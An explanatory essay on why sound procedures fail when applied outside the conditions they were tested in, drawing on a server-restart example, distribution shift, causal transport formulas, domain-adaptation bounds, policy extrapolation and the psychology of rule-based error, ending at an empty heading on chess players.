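# Applying tested procedures outside the conditions they were tested in

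## What a tested procedure is and how it comes to be misapplied

A procedure is a repeatable set of steps for reaching a result. It may be written in a manual, remembered by a nurse, coded in a script or learned by a machine-learning model. People adopt a procedure because it has worked, then use it at other times and in other places. This usually goes well, but occasionally the new situation lacks a condition that was always present before and that nobody thought of as part of the procedure. Following the steps correctly then does harm. The problem occurs in medicine, aviation, industrial safety and software engineering, and more recently in the use of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser.

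### One restart, two machines

Suppose a small company runs a website from several web servers, computers that send pages to visitors and store nothing themselves. Now and then one hangs, meaning it stays switched on but stops responding. Restarting it fixes the problem within a minute. After a few hundred restarts without trouble, the staff write an instruction that says "If a machine stops responding, restart it." One night the machine that holds the order database hangs while writing to disk. An engineer follows the instruction and the machine comes back, but the next morning the staff can't find some of the orders.

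The instruction was sensible. *Microreboot*, by Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, explains why restarting cures so many failures of internet services even when nobody knows the cause. A restart frees memory and other resources that a faulty program has failed to release, it does not depend on that program working properly, and it returns the software to its starting state, which is often the state that engineers understand and have tested best. The paper also explains that a restart loses data when a program treats the data as saved while it is still only in memory, because the restart wipes the memory. Data on disk can be damaged too. According to *Corrupted MyISAM Tables*, a page of the manual for the common database program MySQL, killing the program in the middle of a write can corrupt tables in the MyISAM storage format. One typical symptom is a query that returns incomplete results,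 so the engineer may well believe that the restart worked.

*Validation* means checking, by test or experience, that a procedure gives the intended result under stated conditions. The quality standard ISO 9000:2015, whose definition NIST's *validation* reproduces, ties it to "a specific intended use or application". Under that definition, a company can validate a restart only for a particular system and purpose. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, adds that the conditions may be real or simulated. The company's few hundred restarts were a fairly good validation by experience, but only for web servers.

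The *tested conditions* are the circumstances present during validation, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The *scope* of the procedure is the range of conditions in which there is good reason to expect it to work. Scope is normally wider than the tested conditions (it surely includes a new web server of the same make) but may be narrower than a user assumes. A *scope condition* is a circumstance that must hold for the procedure to work safely, in this case that the machine has no unsaved or half-written data to lose. An *entry condition* is a sign the user must check for before starting. The company's instruction had one entry condition, an unresponsive machine, and the database met it just as the web servers did.

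An entry condition can be a poor test of the scope condition behind it, as an example from Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers, shows. When a computer stops responding, an operator can force Kubernetes to delete its record of the copy of a program that was running there, so that a replacement can start. The scope condition is that the old copy has stopped. Otherwise two copies with the same identity may run at once, and data may be lost. The lack of response doesn't show that the copy has stopped, because a broken network connection looks the same from outside as a dead computer. *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* advises removing the computer from the system once someone has confirmed that it is dead (powered down, for example), and repairing the network or waiting if only the network has failed. Confirming that the computer is dead is a better entry condition because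 it establishes that the old copy has stopped.

### What the record of a test leaves out

The company's log would have contained a date, a machine and a note such as "hung, restarted, fine after 40 seconds", but not the fact that the machine stored nothing, because that was true every time and nobody had a reason to write it down. Records of tests generally contain the steps, the outcome and whatever circumstances someone thought worth noting. A circumstance that never varied is easy to overlook, and nobody has tried the procedure without it.

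Attempts to repeat biology experiments from published papers give some idea of how much written procedures leave out. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, selected 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and tried to write a complete protocol for each from the published text. They could not complete any of the protocols without asking the original authors questions. Seventeen experiments needed few clarifications, 77 needed some, and 99 needed moderate to extreme clarification. In one of the worst cases, the paper left out how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse and on which days they had taken measurements. For 32% of the experiments, the original authors gave no useful help or did not reply. A similar project in Brazil had the same difficulty. *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility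 Initiative* describes laboratory steps that researchers carry out from personal experience and never explicitly record.

These figures may overstate how much is left out of instructions written for colleagues, because journals limit the length of papers and researchers write them to report a finding. Errington and colleagues also counted gaps in descriptions, and some of the missing details may not have affected the result. But if specialists leave this much out when describing their own work to other specialists, we can't expect a complete list of the circumstances behind an ordinary workplace routine. Asking the people who ran the test can recover details they noticed but forgot to write down, but not those they never noticed.

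### Three routes to misapplication

*Misapplication* is using a sound procedure outside its scope. It can happen when someone mistakes a situation for one the procedure covers, deliberately extends the procedure to new situations, or keeps using it after the world has changed.

In mistaken recognition, the user takes the situation for a familiar one. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives the example of a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and fails to identify meningitis. The doctor's routine for flu is good, and that week it is probably right for nearly every feverish child. Reason classes this as one kind of rule-based mistake, the misapplication of a normally good rule by someone who has missed the signs against it. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator NOPSEMA, traces such errors to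 earlier success, which leads people to expect the rule to work again in a similar situation. If the company's engineer simply saw another hung machine, he made this kind of mistake.

In deliberate extension, by contrast, the user knows the use is new. A cook who has made the same cake for years doubles the quantities for a party, puts everything in one deep tin, bakes it for the usual time and serves a cake that is raw in the middle. The company would make the same mistake if it noticed how much downtime the restarts had saved and installed an automatic restart on every machine it owned. In both cases, success in the old use replaces a test in the new one. Extension can be sound when the procedure is tested in the new use first. NIST's *Validation*, an entry in a technical lexicon, gives the example of a method that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water and may also validate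 for human serum, by testing it in serum before relying on it there.

A procedure can also be misapplied because the world changes while the procedure stays the same. Someone who has wiped the kitchen worktop with vinegar for ten years might have a marble worktop fitted and keep using vinegar, even though acid etches marble. In the company's case, suppose that the developers redesign the website so that the web servers keep visitors' shopping baskets in memory. Candea and colleagues note that many commercial servers hold session data this way and lose it in a crash. A restart that was harmless last week now empties the baskets, although the machines have the same names and hang in the same way, and the instruction has not changed. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study a general form of this problem as *distribution shift*, a difference between the mix of cases in training or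 testing and the mix in use.

The routes can combine, and investigators may not always be able to tell them apart afterwards. It still helps to separate them, because the chance to catch the error comes at a different point in each. The doctor could have caught it by examining the patient further. An extension involves a decision, which somebody else can review. When the world changes, there may be no decision about the procedure to review. The developers who moved the baskets into memory may never have heard of the restart instruction, and the engineer who follows it may not know that the baskets were moved.

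### Slips, violations and bad procedures

A *slip* is a wrong action taken by accident. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives pressing the wrong button and reading the wrong gauge as examples. An engineer who means to restart a web server but types the database machine's name has made a slip, because he never judged that a restart would suit the database.

Misapplying a procedure can be hard to distinguish from a slip, in which a strong habit takes over. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. He normally drove that route in a single-decker. Reason classifies the error as a slip because the driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker, although it resembles misapplication in that he followed a sound route without accounting for the height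 of the bus. Had he thought about the height and decided that the bus would fit, the same crash would have been a mistake of judgement. The classification therefore depends on what the person had in mind, which is often hard to establish, and HSE accepts that some errors do not fit a single category. The distinction matters in practice because HSE holds that training cannot eliminate slips, though better design can make them less likely, whereas for mistakes it emphasises training.

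A *violation* is knowingly breaking a rule. If the company had forbidden database restarts without a manager's approval and the engineer went ahead anyway, that would be a violation, whatever happened to the orders. In the original story he broke no rule, and following the rule caused the damage. The worst example of harm from following a rule in Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* is the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in 1988. After an explosion, the emergency procedures required the crew to gather in the galley area of the accommodation, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who complied died. The survivors included divers who disregarded the instruction and climbed down to the bottom of the platform. Demanding stricter compliance after every accident would not prevent deaths like these.

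A *bad procedure*, in the narrow sense, is wrong even in its own conditions. A restart script that brings the web servers back with the wrong settings is bad even on the machines it was written for. Reason uses the phrase more broadly, to include procedures that were unworkable in the current situation, out of date, unknown to the staff or impossible to find. He reports that nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry stemmed from bad procedures in this broader sense. Some of those cases would be misapplications of sound procedures, but the figure doesn't show how many.

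### Why refusing to generalise is no way out

Restricting a procedure to exactly the conditions it was tested in would prevent misapplication only by ruling out every use. The next web server to hang will have been running for a different length of time, under different traffic, perhaps with a different fault. Whoever restarts it is relying on a judgement that these differences do not matter, and a longer instruction would not remove the need for that judgement. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, argues that procedures can never fully specify the circumstances they apply to. His example is the checklist that airline pilots run through before landing. Most of its items are mechanical and could be automated, yet when Dekker wrote, no airliner had a fully automated checklist. Landings differ in timing, workload and priorities, and someone has to fit the list to each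 one.

The company would also be wrong to ban restarts of all databases after losing its orders, though this broader rule is more tempting. MySQL's *InnoDB Recovery* recommends a restart after an unexpected stop for databases that use InnoDB, another of the program's storage formats. The software replays its log of recorded changes and then undoes any incomplete transactions. Undoing a transaction can take three or four times as long as the transaction had been running, but in most situations the staff don't need to do anything more. Under the ban, a hung InnoDB database would stay down while customers went elsewhere. Whether a restart is safe depends on how the storage format handles a half-finished write.

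People can therefore make two opposite errors: using a procedure where it does harm, and refusing a procedure, or failing to adapt it, where it would have helped. Dekker describes how people in the middle of a task can be blamed either way, for inflexibility if they keep to the written steps when the signs call for a change, or for deviating if they change the steps without full knowledge and it goes badly. His example is the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 after smoke entered the cockpit, killing all 229 people on board. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the smoke and fire checklists. Dekker sees the checklist work as increasingly detached from what the fire was doing, but he grants that the crew could not be sure how badly damaged the aircraft was or whether a hurried landing would succeed. The case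 illustrates the dilemma, but it is weaker evidence that the co-pilot's plan would have worked.

Let *p* be the chance that a scope condition is missing, *H* the harm of going ahead without it, and *B* the benefit if the condition holds. Going ahead is better than doing nothing when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the lost orders would cost a hundred times what a quick recovery saves, the engineer should restart only when the chance of a half-finished write is below about 1%. If the harm is a hundredth of the benefit, he can restart as long as that chance is below about 99%.

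Requiring more certainty before anyone acts reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Dekker argues that pressure to comply leads people to wait for more evidence before they adapt, in situations where waiting may do the most harm. It works better to lower *H* or to find out more about *p* before acting. Candea and colleagues lowered *H* by rebuilding an auction website so that its components kept all important data in separate stores. Engineers could then restart a single component with little disruption at the slightest hint of failure, even when the diagnosis might be wrong. The restart command they added will run on any application on that platform but is safe only for applications built this way, so its use still has a scope condition. To find out more about *p*, the company could simply put a note beside each database saying which storage format it uses.

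## What a successful test shows about other conditions

Suppose the company has restarted hung web servers 300 times and every restart has worked. The true failure rate could still be above zero. A procedure that fails once in 200 uses has about a 22% chance of succeeding 300 times in a row. If the failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The approximation is good once *n* is above 30. For the company's 300 restarts, the bound is 1%.

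The calculation assumes that every trial, and every later use, is an independent draw from the same mix of cases. The 1% bound therefore applies only to hung web servers like those in the log, and the company has no bound for its database. Another 2,700 web server restarts without a failure would lower the bound for web servers to 0.1%, but the database would still have none. Engineers had a similar gap in their record of the space shuttle's O-ring seals before the Challenger launch in 1986, because no earlier shuttle had launched in such cold weather. The bound also covers only the failures that somebody noticed, and nobody noticed the lost orders until the next morning.

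Anyone who applies a test result to new conditions assumes that some things stay the same. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and philosophers have worked out in some detail what that assumption must include. The test can't provide evidence for the assumption, so the evidence usually has to come from the new conditions.

### The same restart with a different mix of machines

Suppose a restart succeeds on 99% of idle machines and on 60% of machines in the middle of a write. The company tests it on a group of machines of which 95% are idle when they hang. The overall success rate is

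0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705

or 97.05%. The company then uses the restart on a group in which only half the machines are idle:

0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.795

The failure rate has risen about sevenfold, from 2.95% to 20.5%, although the restart works just as well as before on each kind of machine.

This is a distribution shift, which probability theory can describe more exactly. Let x be the features of a case, such as the make of the machine and whether it is writing, and let y be the outcome. The probability of meeting a case with a particular x and y is P(x) × P(y|x), where P(x) is how common cases with those features are and P(y|x) is the chance of that outcome in such a case. In a lecture on the subject, Tian (2024) calls a change in P(x) *covariate shift* and a change in P(y|x) *posterior drift*. Which one the company has depends on what its staff record. If they record whether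 each machine was writing, it is a covariate shift. If they record only that the machine had hung, x is the same in both groups but the chance of success given x has fallen, which is posterior drift.

The staff are also more likely to catch the problem if they log whether each machine was idle or in the middle of a write. In 300 test restarts, about 15 would be on machines in the middle of a write, and about six of those would fail, compared with about three of the 285 on idle machines. The log would make this difference fairly obvious. If it didn't include the machine's state, the staff would see nine failures in 300 and probably put them down to bad luck.

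Now suppose that every machine in the test was idle. The company would see 99% success no matter how often restarts in the middle of a write work. If half the machines are idle in later use and half are in the middle of a write, overall success could be anywhere from 49.5% to 99.5%. More tests on idle machines would not narrow that range.

A small test of restarts in the middle of a write would help far more. If 40% of these restarts fail, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 0.6%, so ten deliberate trials on spare machines would almost certainly expose the problem. Ruling out a rare failure takes longer. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate for these machines down to 1%, the company needs 300 restarts in the middle of a write without a failure. If it waits for these to occur at the original rate of one in twenty, it will need about 6,000 restarts in all.

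### A formula for carrying a result across

If the test included every kind of case, the company can predict the success rate in a new mix by reweighting its results, which is how the 79.5% came about. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where the average age is higher. They measure the effect separately in each age group and weight the results by the ages of New Yorkers:

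P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

In this formula, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the characteristic that differs between the cities, here age. P stands for probabilities in the study population, and P* for those in the target population. P(y|do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among people of age z in Los Angeles when researchers give them treatment x, and P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers of age z. Σz means adding over all ages. The left-hand side is the probability of y if somebody gave the treatment in New York, where nobody has run a trial.

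The notation do(x) means that someone sets x rather than finding it already set. In the Los Angeles example, older people seek treatment more often, so comparing people who happened to take it with those who did not would mix up the effects of treatment and age. The company could make a similar mistake. If its experienced engineers avoid restarting any machine they suspect of writing, the success rate in their log will be higher than the rate for a script that restarts every hung machine.

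Pearl and Bareinboim call the conditions for such a transfer *licensing assumptions*. The main one for this formula is that the treatment has the same effect in both cities within each age group. To state this exactly, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and add a marker S with an arrow to each variable that may work differently in the two populations. The chosen characteristics z are sufficient, or *S-admissible*, if S gives no further information about y once someone has set x and knows z. The researchers must also observe z before the treatment, so that the treatment cannot change it.

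This condition would not hold for the restart calculation if the new machines also used a storage format that recovers less well from an interrupted write. The 60% figure would then be wrong for them, and reweighting the old results could not correct it. The formula also requires a result for every kind of case that occurs in the target. If no machine in the test was in the middle of a write, the company has no value of P(y|do(x), z) for that case.

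Adjusting for the wrong z can give a wrong answer even when the numbers are accurate. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the researchers did not record age and used language skill instead. Language skill varies with age but does not affect the treatment or the outcome, and it differs between the two cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles average applies to New York without adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, it may need adjusting. The data fit both explanations equally well because nobody measured age, so the researchers have to know something about the causes to choose between them.

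The treatment may also change z, as when a drug changes a marker such as cholesterol. The correct weights are then different, and they again depend on the causal diagram. In one case that Pearl and Bareinboim work through, the populations differ only in how the drug affects the marker, and nothing else influences both the drug's use and the marker. The weights are then P*(z|x), the distribution of the marker among people in the target population who take the drug.

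Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their diagrams make the assumptions visible but give no grounds for believing them. Pearl and Bareinboim also accept that the analyst must already know, at least roughly, where the two populations may differ. An analyst who suspects a difference in every variable has to mark each one with an S, and the experiment then contributes nothing to the prediction.

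### A bound on error in a new domain

Machine-learning researchers meet the same problem with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as email into spam and not spam. A developer may train a spam filter on the mail of existing users, with the correct answers attached, and then install it for a new user whose mail is different. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly such a transfer can go. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, it is

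εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(Dₛ, Dₜ) + λ

The trained classifier is h, εₛ(h) is its error rate in the source domain, where the developer trained it, and εₜ(h) is its error rate in the target domain, where people will use it. Dₛ and Dₜ are the distributions of cases in the two domains, and d measures how far apart they are. The share of cases on which two classifiers disagree can differ between the domains, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair of classifiers that the learning method could have produced. λ is the lowest sum of error rates in the two domains that any single one of those classifiers could achieve.

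The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, g. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than in the source domain, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of g's errors in the two domains.

Developers can measure the first two terms fairly easily. They get the source error from an ordinary test. To measure d, they need examples from both domains but not the correct answers, because d depends only on whether classifiers disagree. Ben-David and colleagues approximated d by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The better the classifier does, the further apart the domains are.

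λ is harder because it depends on the correct answers in the target domain. Suppose web servers and databases send identical signals when they hang, and restarting is always safe for the web servers and always harmful for the databases. A classifier that sees only the signals, trained on web servers, will label every restart safe and make no errors in the source domain. The distance d is zero because the signals look the same. But any classifier that is right about a signal from a web server is wrong about the same signal from a database, so its two error rates always add up to 1. λ is therefore 1, and the trained classifier is wrong about every database. Nothing in the signals would have warned the developer.

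As Ben-David and colleagues point out, a developer who had enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from another domain. In their experiments, they assumed that λ was small. They trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable product reviews on Amazon, using books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as source domains and clothing as the target. The assumption was reasonable there, since a classifier that gave weight to generally positive and negative words would probably do well in all five domains. They had no comparable reason to assume a small λ for domains in general.

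The results support using the theory to judge which transfers are riskier, but not to calculate the risk. More distant source domains led to more errors on clothing. But for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of guessing at random between two categories. Ben-David and colleagues also extended the theory to training on a mixture of source and target data. With values close to those in their experiments, once the developer has about 3,130 labelled target examples, the extended bound is lowest when the source data is ignored completely, however much of it there is.

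### A nutrition programme in two countries

To work out which circumstances a procedure depends on, people need an account of how it produces its result, because a formula or a bound doesn't identify those circumstances. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term *support factors* for the other things that must be in place for a cause to have its effect. A struck match, for example, lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen around it. A support factor is therefore one kind of scope condition.

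Cartwright (2012) gives the example of a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined feeding, health measures and teaching pregnant women how to nourish their children. It covered the rural areas of the districts with the worst nutrition, which made up about half the state and had a rural population of about 9 million. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, counted it among the very few programmes in the world that had reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period. Cartwright reports that malnutrition fell at a significant rate, and that World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the same areas. Because that estimate covers several programmes, this one's own share is less certain.

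Bangladesh modelled a project on the Tamil Nadu programme, with disappointing results. *Making your policy work for you*, a report of a talk by Cartwright, attributes the failure to how households in Bangladesh handle food. Men obtain it, and in many extended families mothers-in-law decide who gets what, so a mother who has learned how to feed her child better may be unable to do so. On this account, the programme had relied in Tamil Nadu on mothers' control over food, which many mothers in Bangladesh lacked.

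White and Masset (2007) evaluated the Bangladesh project in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition* and gave a different explanation. They found that both the counselling and the feeding were poorly targeted and failed to reach the intended groups. Among women who did receive counselling, it changed knowledge more than behaviour, a gap they attributed to a shortage of resources, including time.

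The two explanations are compatible, since a mother can lack both time and authority, but they call for different remedies. Inviting mothers-in-law to the classes would not give mothers more time, and neither including mothers-in-law nor freeing up mothers' time would help a family that the project never reached. Poor targeting is a fault in how the project was run, and it could have reduced the project's effect even in a place with every support factor. The case is good evidence that a successful programme can disappoint elsewhere, but weaker evidence that mothers-in-law were the reason.

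Williams (2018), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, explains how to look for such problems before a programme moves. A policy works through a chain of steps from activities to final outcomes, and each step relies on assumptions about its context, such as the target group, the organisation doing the work, the scale and other policies in force. In the nutrition case, the project has to reach the right mothers, who must learn from the advice and have the time, money and authority to act on it, and the food must then reach the child. Planners can check each of these conditions in the new place. An evaluator who recorded only that malnutrition had fallen in Tamil Nadu would not know which steps had been easy there and might be hard in Bangladesh.

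### The extrapolator's circle

To check the chain step by step, the company has to know whether the new database is like its web servers in the ways that matter. But staff who know enough about the database to judge that may already know what a restart does to it, and then they don't need the company's record with web servers. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). It arises wherever people study one population to learn about another that they can't study fully.

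One way around this problem would be to assume that results carry over unless there is a known reason why they shouldn't, which Steel calls *simple induction*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, an essay on the book, Trott points out the odd consequence that the inference becomes easier to justify the less people know about the new setting, because they have fewer reasons for doubt.

Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the population they can study. They then compare that population with the target only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. A late step through which the whole effect must pass is especially useful. If the cause affects that step in the target, earlier differences have not blocked its influence, and researchers do not need to examine them one by one.

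His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, another major cause of the disease, and a trial that deliberately exposed people would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase is similar in all of them. In the second phase, mice make the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The poison also causes a particular DNA change in living rats, and researchers found the same change in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, although they had not traced the whole process in people.

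Steel's method improves on simple induction, but it supports a limited conclusion. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, sets out the theorem behind it. If the process in rats has no pathways that work against each other, and at least some humans have an undisrupted version of it, then the substance raises the risk of cancer in humans. That is enough for a warning about mouldy food, but it does not give the size of the effect, which the company would need to tell a success rate of 99% from one of 60%. Russo adds that medical researchers commonly apply the results of randomised trials to wider populations without comparing mechanisms, so Steel's method does not describe all extrapolation.

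Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that the method is much less help in predicting what a new policy will do. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, and the researchers wanted to know whether the poison had caused the cancer. A government planning a policy usually has no such record of exposure and outcomes. Khosrowi's example is a programme that hands out free insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets reduce malaria where people hang them properly, but people in some places may fish with them instead. If nobody in the new region has ever had a net, statistics from the region can't show whether people there would hang one or whether it would protect them.

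He finds the same circularity in the methods economists use to reweight results, which resemble the transport formula. Suppose schooling raises test scores by *b* + *gW*, where *W* is the amount of extra teaching a pupil receives and *g* is how much each unit of it adds to the effect. An economist can measure *W* in a new place and adjust for it, but only if *g* is the same there. It may not be, because extra lessons might help pupils in one town and hold them back in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. An experiment in the second town could measure *g*, but it would have to vary the schooling too, so it would measure the effect of schooling directly.

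Khosrowi recommends gathering partial evidence of other kinds. For the bed nets, researchers could test whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. People may misjudge or misreport their behaviour, so he advises checking their answers against other sources. Such evidence won't yield an exact prediction, but it can make the assumption behind a prediction more credible.

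The circle is an objection to drawing conclusions about a new setting without trying the procedure there, so it doesn't apply to a small trial. If the company can restart ten spare databases in the middle of a write, it should do that and not worry about how closely databases resemble web servers. The problem is serious where a trial would be dangerous, unethical or very slow.

Even a trial in the right place can mislead if the procedure changes the setting. Trott recounts one of Steel's examples, a government irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first villagers were better off, including those with little land, who lived on wages, and a trial that ended then would have been recorded as a success. But growing two crops meant harvesting quickly, and landowners found that renting combine harvesters suited them better than hiring labourers,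 so poor villagers' wages suffered. The project also undermined the customs by which wealthier farmers had held feasts and paid harvest bonuses to be sure of labour later.

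## How people pick a familiar procedure for the wrong situation

People can't compare a new setting with an old one until they notice that the setting is new. The engineer who restarts the order database in the middle of the night hasn't noticed, because he sees a hung machine and has restarted hung machines hundreds of times. Psychologists have studied why this kind of recognition is usually right, and why a person can carry on despite a warning sign in plain view.

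### Skills, rules and knowledge

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), the Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen divided skilled work into three levels. At the *skill-based* level, people perform practised movements smoothly and without conscious attention, as when an engineer types a command he has typed hundreds of times. At the *rule-based* level, the engineer follows a stored rule that combines such movements to handle a familiar situation. He may have learned the rule from experience or from a colleague, and can usually state it. At the *knowledge-based* level, he has no rule, so he has to set a goal, think of possible plans and use his understanding of the system to predict what each would do.

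People also use information differently at each level. Someone following rules treats it as a *sign*, a cue for a learned action. Someone reasoning about how the system works treats it as a *symbol*, which stands for something happening inside the system. "No response" is a sign if it makes the engineer reach for the restart command, and a symbol if it makes him ask what the machine was doing when it stopped. Only the second reading could lead him to the half-written data, because, as Rasmussen points out, people can't use signs to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. His evidence that it is hard to switch from following rules to reasoning comes from the testimony of operators at Three Mile Island, the site of a 1979 nuclear accident.

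People can also follow a wrong rule for a long time before anyone notices. They often have no explicit goal in mind, and the result may come only after many steps. To notice a problem sooner, they would have to reason about the system while carrying out the rule. Chris Johnson writes in teaching notes on human error that people would rather use a rule, even a wrong one, than make the effort of working at the knowledge level.

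Rasmussen did not regard this as a defect, since acting on signs is normally the efficient way to work. Experts rely on it heavily. According to Reason, in *Decision Making in the Real World*, a set of slides for aviators, experts tend to think of one workable option rather than a list. They differ from novices in how they read a situation, not in how well they reason. An expert who misreads the situation may therefore have no second option ready.

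### How one rule beats another

Often more than one rule fits a situation. Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) explains which one a person follows, using a theory of learning by the computer scientist John Holland and three colleagues. In this theory, as one of those colleagues describes it (Holyoak, 1989), people build mental models that guide their inferences, and they revise those models after feedback. The models can consist of rules of the form "if this condition, then this action".

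In Reason's account, four things decide which of several competing rules a person applies. The rule's condition must match something the person has noticed or is thinking about. Among the rules that meet this requirement, one is more likely to be chosen if it has a good record of past success (*strength*), closely describes the present situation (*specificity*), and is supported by other rules and beliefs active at the time. A *countersign* is information showing that a general rule does not apply here, but the person has to notice it among *nonsigns*, which have no bearing on any rule.

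Suppose the engineer knows two rules. One is to restart a hung machine, which has worked 300 times. The other is to wait if the disk light is flickering, which a colleague taught him and which has worked five times. The database server hangs with its disk light flickering. If he is working from home, he sees only "no response", so only the first rule matches. If he is standing in front of the machine and sees the light, both rules match.

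Holland wrote computer programs in which rules compete by making bids. In a simple version, a rule's bid is proportional to its strength times its specificity. If strength is the number of past successes and specificity is the number of conditions, the restart rule bids 300 × 1 = 300 and the waiting rule bids 5 × 2 = 10. The waiting rule describes the situation better, but it would need more than 150 successes to win. Support may widen the gap, because the alarm is for a website outage and the last three such alarms all came from web servers. The engineer can then dismiss the light as a nonsign, since the lights on web servers also flicker when they write to their logs, and he restarts the machine.

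Psychologists call this a *strong-but-wrong* error. The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* defines it as behaviour that fits past practice rather than current circumstances. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a training document that follows Reason's classification, also lists first exceptions and information overload among the reasons people misapply good rules. A first exception, the first case a person meets that the usual rule doesn't fit, is especially dangerous because the person has never needed another rule. If the colleague had not mentioned the disk light, there would have been no other rule to weigh against restarting.

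Reason calls the reliance on past success *frequency-gambling*. His slides ask who said that the lamps were going out all over Europe. The answer is Sir Edward Grey, but Reason expects most people to say Winston Churchill because his name is more familiar.

This kind of gamble usually succeeds. Suppose that of 1,000 hung machines, ten are databases in the middle of a write. All ten have flickering lights, as do 99 of the other machines. An engineer who restarts a machine despite its flickering light will do no harm 91% of the time, and each success strengthens the rule, however much the rare failures cost. But a 9% risk is far too high when the lost orders cost a hundred times what a quick restart saves.

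The bids of 300 and 10 are only an illustration. Nobody can directly observe the strength of a rule in an engineer's head, and one memorable disaster may count for far more than one failure in a list. Without separate measurements of the four influences, Reason's model can also explain almost any choice after the event. If the engineer had waited, for example, someone could have attributed that choice to specificity. Testing the model requires changing the strength of a rule and seeing whether people's choices change with it.

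### Water jars

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a quantity of water using three jars of fixed size. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, they can fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 100 (B − A − 2C). One group solved five practice problems that all needed this method, and a control group skipped the practice. Both groups then received problems like the last two in this table.

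| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Both methods solve the problem in the second row, but the short one takes a single pouring. Most people who had practised the long method used it, while nearly everyone in the control group used the short one. The third row is the *extinction problem*, which the long method cannot solve. Many people who had practised that method failed to solve the problem.

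The original study included 483 children, and the effect appeared across the whole range of measured intelligence. Luchins later gave the problems to a class of 98 schoolchildren as a timed test. He told them it would affect their grades, and the experimenters remarked on how slow they were. Only two pupils used the direct method on the problems that allowed both, and only three solved the extinction problem. Without this pressure, about 70% of the children kept to the long method and 58% failed the extinction problem. Luchins found that warning people "Don't be blind" helped. More than half then used the simplest solution on the remaining problems, though some children took the phrase as just more words to remember.

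The practice changed only the strength of one method, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that past success affects choice. But using the long method on the second row is hardly a mistake. It gives the right answer, and a child who has just solved five problems with it can save thought by using it again. After five similar problems in a row from a teacher, the child also has fair reason to expect a similar sixth. Psychologists later used the jars to test for rigid personality. Levitt (1956) reviewed that work in *The Water-Jar Einstellung Test as a Measure of Rigidity* and found little support for this use. His criticism concerns differences between people and does not undermine the difference between the groups.

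The extinction problem is closer to misapplication, but there the child can see at once that the method has failed. The long method gives 42 when the target is 25, whereas the engineer's database comes back up and looks healthy. The extinction problem shows that a familiar method can hinder the search for another even after it has visibly failed.

### What chess players looked at

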